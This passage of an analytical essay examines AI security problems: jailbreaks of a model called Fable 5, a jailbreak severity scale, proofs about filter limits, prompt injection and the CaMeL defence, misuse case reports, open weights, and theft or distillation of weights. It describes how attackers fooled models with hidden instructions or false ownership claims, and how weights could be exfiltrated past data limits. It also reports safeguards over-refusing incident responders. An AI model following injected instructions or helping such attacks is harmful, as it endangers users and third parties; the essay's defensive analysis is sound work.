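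By Sunday evening more than 40 security experts had signed an open letter siding with Anthropic, organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports their argument that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, while attackers could get the same capability elsewhere, including from Chinese models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the research, wrote that finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day, according to CyberScoop. The signatories had an interest in getting their tools back, but other people can check their claim about other models, and Anthropic's tests supported it.

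Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by AI agents within days. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 of them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.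 Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

In the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic repeated that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The government thus in practice accepted a managed problem when it let the model back with one jailbreak closed and no promise that there wouldn't be another.

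### A scale for jailbreaks

During those 19 days nobody had an agreed way to say how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four points:

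- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

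Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to it then would have scored above zero. A jailbreak that leads a model to it today scores zero because every security scanner detects it. By Anthropic's account, the technique Amazon reported would presumably score zero too. Officials who disagreed could at least have disputed a specific score.

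The scale is better for comparing jailbreaks than for measuring danger. If three companies release powerful models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a fourth company's model may score zero because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, even though the world has become more dangerous. That score is sensible for deciding whether to recall the fourth model, but it also suits a company that defends its model by pointing to its competitors'. CNAS proposed a similar set of tests and usefully added one for whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout an AI agent's long task or only for a single answer.

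The new vocabulary also allows more careful claims. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, which the company expects people to find.

### Proofs about filters

The fourth premise is that no defence is dominant. Two papers examine whether AI filters have limits like the one Cohen proved for virus detectors.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) concludes that it is undecidable whether the meaning of a model's output is permissible, so no filter can judge this perfectly. The paper applies Rice's theorem about programs to models, because models can follow instructions much as a computer runs a program.

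This result depends on answers having no length limit. A real model's answers are limited in length, so there are finitely many of them, and in principle someone could sort them all into permitted and forbidden. The list would be far too long for anyone to write, but a problem is undecidable only if no algorithm could solve it, even with unlimited time.

Their second argument matters more in practice. A knowledgeable attacker can sometimes assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, each harmless on its own, so a filter that checks answers one at a time won't catch it. The argument depends on the attacker knowing which pieces are needed and how they fit together. An expert might know this, but a beginner, who has the most to gain from the model, often won't. A company can also look for the pattern across a user's conversations, as OpenAI does for accounts it considers high-risk.

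Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security instead of relying on ever better filters. For example, a company can restrict who uses the model or limit its output to a set of approved answers. A library chatbot limited to 200 prepared answers would be very hard to misuse, but it would be little use for anything besides the library's questions, so this solution suits narrow products.

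Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* to show limits on filtering, without assuming that answers can be unlimited in length. A filter checks everything, so it usually has to run much faster and use much less computation than the model it guards. The model can therefore solve some problems that the filter can't. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, the researchers prove that for some models no efficient filter on requests can work, because attackers can easily produce harmful requests that the filter can't tell from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is just as hard.

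The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not how often a filter on a commercial product will fail or how hard a failure will be to find. Defenders still have several options. They can use a filter with as much computing power as the model, which might double the cost of each answer. They can block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is also a way around Cohen's theorem. Or they can build the judgement into the model itself, as Ball and colleagues think they must.

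Companies have already started building defences inside the model. OpenAI's improvement from 59% to 91.5% came from training the model to refuse. For GPT-5.6 it also added classifiers that read the model's internal signals. The theorem doesn't rule these out, because it covers only filters that can't see inside the model, but nobody has proved that they work against every attack. The proofs therefore support the fourth premise for outside filters that use little compute, and leave it open for defences inside the model.

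### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in a prompt injection the user is the victim of instructions hidden by a stranger. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which suggests that the same remedy might work.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC, Britain's cyber security centre, in December 2025, argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. A parameterised query keeps the database command separate from the visitor's text. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, and repeatedly predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model has no built-in boundary that enforces the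 difference. The NCSC advises designers to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and to limit the damage this can cause. If the remaining risk is still too high, they may have to choose a different tool.

OpenAI's post about its Atlas browser, also from December 2025, compared prompt injection with scams and social engineering, which people have never fully solved either. The comparison is partly fair, because a good fake invoice looks real to both people and models. But a scammer has to deceive each person separately, while an email that fools one copy of a model may fool millions. The attacker can also practise on his own copy, and the company can't stop him by closing the account where the attack happens, because that account belongs to the victim.

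Training has made models much harder to fool. OpenAI used an automated attacker to test its "dots", AI agents that run continuously and handle a user's email and other work. It reports that in 100 trials the agents received 16,600 attack emails among 33,400 ordinary ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. In another test, the attacker adapted by revising its email after each failure, but all 2,638 attempts failed.

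These results are impressive, but they don't prove that the success rate is zero. An attack with a one in 1,000 chance of working would fail 2,638 independent times in a row about 7% of the time. Even a much lower rate matters at scale. If ten million agents each read one attack email a day and one in a million attacks worked, attacks would succeed against ten users every day. OpenAI's human testers initially found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. The company changed its rules, which fixed the problems in the situations it retested. It says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities, and that it released the agents because attackers would need particular conditions to exploit those vulnerabilities.

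The comparison with scams also suggests a different kind of defence. A hardware key protects an employee even if a fake page fools her. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a design in which a fooled model can't do much harm.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and tells it that his address is in the meeting notes.

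1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address and the name. It can't send email or take any other action.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of information came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks this record against a set of rules. One rule might be that a document may go only to people who already have permission to read it.

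Suppose a stranger has added a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's tax documents. The second model may treat this as a genuine instruction, but the program has no step for forwarding them, and nothing in the notes can add one. The stranger might instead replace Bob's address with his own. The program would then try to send the document to the stranger, but the rule in step 4 would stop it because he isn't a permitted reader.

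CaMeL shares the properties of security problems that have been solved. Its rule is exact because software can check whether a document is going to a permitted reader, and untrusted text can't become part of the program. The defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising a malicious instruction. An attacker gains nothing by making an email more persuasive, because the only model it can manipulate has no power to act.

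CaMeL's security guarantee has moderate drawbacks. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with the guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes each task more expensive. A company might accept these drawbacks for an agent that handles bank transfers but not for one that suggests restaurants.

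Several problems remain. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, a hidden instruction can still make the summary false, because writing a false summary requires no forbidden action. Somebody also has to write the rules, and rules that permit too much don't protect the user. The software can ask the user when it is unsure, but a person who gets 30 such requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. Information can also leak through side effects that the design doesn't control, just as Spectre exploited side effects that the seL4 proof didn't cover.

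CaMeL also has to plan its steps before it reads untrusted text. This works well for "send Bob the document" but badly for "read my email and deal with whatever comes up", where the text determines what to do next. OpenAI's dots do the second kind of work, and customers may well prefer agents like that. Prompt injection could therefore be solved for agents with narrow jobs while companies continue to manage it for the agents that do the most. CaMeL doesn't stop jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted, and in a jailbreak the user's request is the attack.

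## Misuse of capable models

A person who wants to do harm doesn't always need a jailbreak. Suppose a man has stolen somebody's bank password and wants to know how long he has to empty the account. He asks a chatbot how quickly banks freeze an account after a customer reports a theft. Worried customers ask the same thing, so the chatbot should answer. The man has misused the model, but no safeguard has failed, because the developer wants people to have that answer.

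### Intent that isn't in the text

With a jailbreak, the developer knows which answer it meant to withhold. It can't know in the bank example, because the thief and the customer type the same words. If 1,000 people ask the question and one of them is a thief, a filter that uses only the text must allow all the requests or block them all, however sophisticated it is. To do better, it needs information from outside the text, such as who the user is or what else they have asked.

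Such requests are common in biology. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that developing a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

Sometimes even the user doesn't know what the work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a similar recent case on a smaller scale, in which a Russian propaganda operation set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did its research in good faith. If one of them had asked a chatbot for help, even perfect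 knowledge of that person's intentions would have revealed nothing wrong.

In other cases the harm comes from many requests combined. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find foreign suppliers and write to them for quotes, probably on behalf of military customers. Anthropic says each request looked mundane. The requests can also go to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each one is safe on its own.

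The security problems that have been solved had an exact rule that a machine could check. For misuse, the rule would have to be "don't help people who mean harm", but the text of a request often doesn't show whether the person means harm.

### Who the companies catch

Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users behind them included suspected government spies, criminals, spyware sellers and state propagandists. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had closed over a year for hacking. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. About two-thirds had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

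One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Criminals have long done this by hand. The second premise of the argument that security problems are permanent is that attackers learn from each defence. Attackers were limited mainly by the money this learning costs, and this group has automated much of the learning.

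A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

OpenAI has found more cases of its models being used for scams and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that seems to have defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Some of the staff gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. In June the company closed two groups of accounts that probably came from China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* says one of them had been writing social media comments blaming data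 centres for higher electricity bills. Using AI doesn't guarantee an audience. In one operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch got almost none, and OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by the security company Cisco Talos in August 2026, draws on logs of prompts that attackers had left on computers. It reports that safeguards gave little protection. Many users simply said that they owned the system they were attacking, and the model accepted this. One man, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, wanted a tool that would use them to flood websites with traffic and knock the sites offline. The model started refusing only after it had written him a basic version.

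Talos also read logs from people looking for software flaws, and often couldn't tell whether they were working for a client or only claimed to be. Its analysts had whole conversations and sometimes the user's files, which is much more information than a classifier usually gets.

Anthropic and Cisco Talos disagree somewhat about how much skill attackers need when they use AI. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Talos found that users' existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI, and that beginners ended up with crude tools they couldn't repair. Both may be right if AI has improved everyone's results without closing the gap between beginners and experts. Defenders should then expect many more mediocre attacks and a few that are better than any seen before.

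None of these reports gives a fair sample. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, the companies can describe only the people they caught, and Talos could study only attackers careless enough to leave their logs behind. Nobody can tell from these reports what share of misuse the companies stop.

### What happens after a ban

When a company finds someone misusing its model, it usually closes the accounts, improves its classifiers and warns other companies or the authorities. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI also blocked new registrations by a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia.

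Closing accounts works poorly against organised people. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a service that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days. He then changed the service to send biology requests that Claude would refuse to a more permissive model. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. Some of the work could make a virus more dangerous, but similar work could also lead to a vaccine.

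Criminals also use other people's accounts, so closing an account can punish a victim. One gang broke into a company, stole its access key for an AI service, and used the key for about three weeks to attack others.

A refusal may only send the user elsewhere. A man linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI saw signs that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help only because he later returned and asked it to edit his progress reports.

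### When one success is too many

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a year to get a model's help with some kind of harm, and the safeguards stop 99.99% of them. On average, one attempt a year succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

| Share of attempts stopped | Average successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
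|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |

Stopping all but one in 10,000 attempts would be an excellent result against spam, but even the bottom row may be unacceptable for a biological weapon that could kill a million people.

The tolerable rate of successful misuse falls as the harm from each success grows. Suppose a country is willing to bear an average loss of $1 million a year from each type of misuse. It can then tolerate 500 scams a year that cost $2,000 each, or one $10 million ransomware attack every ten years. An attack that did $1 trillion of damage would be tolerable only once in a million years. If there were 10,000 attempts at such an attack each year, the safeguards could let through no more than one in ten billion. Testers would need to see about 30 billion attempts fail, with no successes,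 to be 95% confident of that rate, so no company could show by testing that its safeguards were reliable enough.

Attempts to misuse a model aren't independent, because people share methods. Suppose that nothing gets through in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year somebody publishes a jailbreak that lets 100 attempts through. The average is one success a year, but the chance of any success in a given year is only 1%. A company could go decades without a successful attempt and then have 100 in one year.

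For the worst harms, there may be no tolerable level of successful attacks, or none that anyone can verify. A developer that calls bioweapons misuse a managed problem, like card fraud, is therefore promising more than that comparison suggests.

### Between an answer and a harm

Someone who gets the answer still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out the attack, and has to avoid attention. If only one in 20 of these people could carry it out, the average would fall from one success a year to one every 20 years, and the chance of at least one success in any given year would fall from 63% to about 5%.

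Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested one of these barriers, laboratory skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI. Staff gave no technical help. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 models), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) and Google (the Gemini 2.5 models), with their safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in the last weeks.

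Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The AI group did get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

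The trial left out finding materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attacker would face more barriers than the volunteers did. But the models it used are now well over a year old. Constantin reports that Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 beats experts on some biology tasks and, in the company's own tests, could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The trial's result is also weak evidence about professionals. The need for practical skill is a barrier to thousands of amateurs, who probably make most of the attempts, but not to a government laboratory.

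The barriers aren't independent either. Someone patient enough to get past a company's classifiers is more likely than most to be patient enough to learn laboratory work, so multiplying the two probabilities understates the danger.

### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far assumes that the model stays on its developer's computers. Some developers publish the weights instead, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, without the developer's classifiers or an account that the developer can monitor. The model can still refuse requests, because its refusal training is part of the weights, but *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post on open models, explains that users can remove the refusals with further training.

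In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used prompts alone to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, in 98% to 100% of their tests. DeepSeek can update the safeguards on its own service, but it can't patch or recall the copies that people have downloaded. Developers can't patch or recall stolen weights either.

Public weights also reduce the value of guarding other models. Safeguards that stop 99.99% of attempts on one model matter only while attackers lack an unguarded model that serves their purpose as well. Talos followed a Spanish-speaking criminal who spent a long time arguing with a model that kept refusing his requests, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work.

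A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of a small model. The model did about as well as usual on other subjects, and it resisted later attempts to teach it the missing material far better than models whose safeguards were added after training. Removing the knowledge comes much closer to designing out the problem than adding a filter does, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

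But the model could still use the missing information if somebody put it in the prompt, so the method hinders beginners more than experts who can look that information up. It also seems hard to apply to hacking, because a model that can write and repair software has most of the knowledge it needs to break software, and few customers would want a model without that knowledge. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on biological risk, calls the whole field of model safeguards "largely a cat-and-mouse game".

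### Restricting access

If a company can't tell a user's intent from the text of a request, it can ask for other evidence. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. A virologist would have to show where she works and what she works on, and the company would keep enough of her data to notice misuse. Everyone else would get a more limited model. Some people who favour restriction also want developers to withhold the weights of the most capable models.

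A developer can restrict parts of a subject without blocking all of it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules its classifier follows, and Constantin reports that the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Virology and toxicology stayed restricted.

The best objection to restricting models is that the restrictions limit only the people who obey them. In July 2026 somebody's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company wrote, in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to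 GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on their own computers. They didn't yet know which model the attacker had used, but no usage policy had stopped the attack.

Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this the "safety penalty". In Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a security specialist argues that defenders should set the limits on their own AI systems, because a refusal in the middle of an investigation gives the intruder time to finish. A trusted-user programme could prevent such refusals for Hugging Face by approving its staff in advance. It would do less for a small hospital that first hears of the programme when it is under attack. An attacker could also join if the programme admitted anyone within the hour who claimed to be under attack.

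### Using the delay

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to spread as more developers learn to build capable models, so they want society to reduce the harm that a given ability does once people have it. For ransomware, police could deter some criminals by catching others, hospitals could patch their systems so that more attacks fail, and good backups would let a hospital reopen in a day instead of a month.

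The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model gaining a dangerous ability and almost anyone being able to get it. She thinks governments should use this time to prepare, because each level of ability becomes cheaper to reach and restrictions can't keep it from spreading for long. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the usual lag at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years.

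One advantage of adaptation over filters is that it doesn't depend on anyone's intent. A parameterised query stops an SQL injection attack whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a hardware key defeats a phishing email however persuasive a model makes it. A company that sells DNA by mail can check orders against known dangerous sequences without knowing whether the customer used a chatbot. Defenders can sometimes specify exactly which later steps to block, even though they may never be able to specify exactly which questions a model must not answer.

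The best objection is that eight months is too short. At the patching rate Jay Jacobs found in 2019, 43% of the flaws a new model reveals would still be unpatched after eight months. Replacing a hospital's old equipment takes years, and so does building factories that could supply a whole country with a new vaccine. Some harms may have no good defence, however long the delay. Governments are also slow to pay for protection against something that hasn't happened yet.

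Restriction and adaptation therefore depend on each other more than their supporters sometimes admit. Attackers' access is delayed only because the companies with the best models keep the weights private and guard their use. If one of these companies published its best model on the day it finished training, hospitals and attackers would get it at the same time, and attackers would have fewer administrative steps to complete before using it.

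## Theft of models

Classifiers and account checks protect a dangerous model only while the developer holds every copy. Someone who wants a copy can steal the weights, or can buy access and train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation. The imitation is usually weaker, and the distiller still has to pay for the training. The claim that security problems are never solved fits distillation much better than the theft of weights, because a company can restrict access to its weights but has to give customers the answers it sells.

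### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, including senior staff at leading AI companies and government security specialists. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, and attackers have already used most of them against other targets. The methods range from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. One tool, a USB cable sold for $180, gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

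RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. A company at a given level can probably stop the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at once | Ordinary security products, a second check besides the password |
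| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews of the defences |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on a standard operation | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
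| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

Levels 4 and 5 differ in the attacker's priorities as much as in skill. The top states can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, while level 5 covers only the few operations they care about most.

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible". It judged that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought that the level 3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a level 5 operation. Public evidence can't settle the disagreement, because most of the state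 attacks that RAND's national security experts knew about had never become public.

### Where the developers stand

Companies say little about which of RAND's levels they have reached. Anthropic aimed the controls it described in May 2025 mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a government, which is close to level 3. Its limit on how fast data can leave resembles a level 4 measure, though RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit. A company doesn't reach a higher level by adopting a few of its measures, because a thief can use whichever route is still weak. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which RAND's level 2 rules out, and expected companies to scale this back.

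Work towards level 5 has begun. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first published in March and updated in June, sets out 43 controls meant to bring AI data centres to that level by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan for them years ahead. A developer can change its software much faster than it can rebuild a data centre designed for a lower level.

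RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do in 2024, but attackers are improving. Now that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network for $168, a small gang may be capable of attacks that once required a syndicate. A company that reached level 3 in 2025 could drop to level 2 if it doesn't keep strengthening its defenses.

### Two cases in October 2026

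In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral said they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

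Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Anthropic says the startup overstated the national security implications and didn't disclose all of its testing, while Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) adds that Anthropic had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws.

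In the other case, OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company added a camera, which filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television. Police arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

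As far as the companies know, no one reached the weights in either case. But Cathedral's agents reached messages about Anthropic's models, and officials say the device at OpenAI was there to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the report on weights, explains that this kind of knowledge is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limiting outgoing data won't stop an engineer from taking a good idea to a rival from memory.

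### One success is enough

A company that stops 999 attempts to steal its model's weights but fails to stop the next has lost them, whereas a spam filter that misses one message in 1,000 is still good. The owner of a stolen password can regain control by resetting it, as a player can regain control in the game FlipIt, and a bank can cancel a stolen card, but nobody can reset weights on a thief's computer. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in January 2024.

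Suppose that thieves have a 2% chance of getting the weights in any month, and that the months are independent. The chance that the company still has the only copies after n months is

0.98^n

which is 78% after one year and 48% after three. A 2% monthly rate of successful fraud attempts might not trouble a bank much, but here it means that theft within three years is slightly more likely than not.

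| Monthly chance of theft | No theft in 8 months | No theft in 1 year | No theft in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 78% | 48% |
| 1% | 92% | 89% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 96% |

The company may not need to keep its model secret for three years, because the best models that anyone can download have been about six to eight months behind the leaders. Once an equally good model is free, a thief gains little by stealing this one. If the secret has to last only eight months, a 2% monthly chance of theft leaves the company an 85% chance of keeping it. To get the same odds over three years, the company would have to cut the monthly chance of theft to about 0.45%. Encrypted medical records need protection for much longer, because they may still be sensitive in 50 years.

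By the time the old model has lost its value, however, the company has a new one to guard, so the guarding never stops. And rivals may be catching up in eight months partly because they copy. If so, better protection would slow them down, and each model would stay worth stealing for longer.

### Getting a large file out

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and they are useful to a thief only if he gets nearly all of them. He could copy a two-terabyte file in 27 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. If the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the building, the copy takes 23 days, during which the company could notice him. That limit still lets the company send customers about 330 answers of 500 words every second.

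A machine that limits outgoing data only counts bytes, so unlike a spam filter, it doesn't have to interpret the content. More sophisticated software won't help a thief unless he can switch off the counter or find another way to get the data out.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave a machine. Some thought such limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Much probably depends on which machines a company limits. A service that sends three billion 500-word answers a day sends out about nine terabytes, more than four times the size of the weights, so a thief who could disguise the weights as answers might hide them in the traffic. There is far less reason to send data out of a research centre's store of saved weights, so a strict limit there would bother few people.

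The thief can also shrink the file by rounding the model's numbers so that each takes up a quarter of the space. The transfer then takes six days instead of 23, but the stolen model is slightly worse. Or he can avoid the network altogether by copying the model to a two-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket.

### The false accounts

Distillers train their own model on another model's outputs, so they don't have to get past the defenses around its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the effort targeted abilities Claude was known for, such as writing code and using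 software tools.

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could produce. Anthropic says that many of the prompts looked harmless on their own. Tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability and sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts, revealed the copying.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the distillers are adaptive adversaries.

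None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Anthropic competes with all of them, and it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, but its post doesn't include the records outsiders would need to check this.

In July American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model on stolen technology. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory and wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development, not just a supplement to it. The agencies also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from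 Claude Fable 5.

If the agencies are right, Moonshot must have worked very fast, because Fable 5 had been available for less than four weeks in total when Shen's article about Kimi K3 appeared. The agencies also say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. At least some of the dates must be wrong, though the copying may still have happened.

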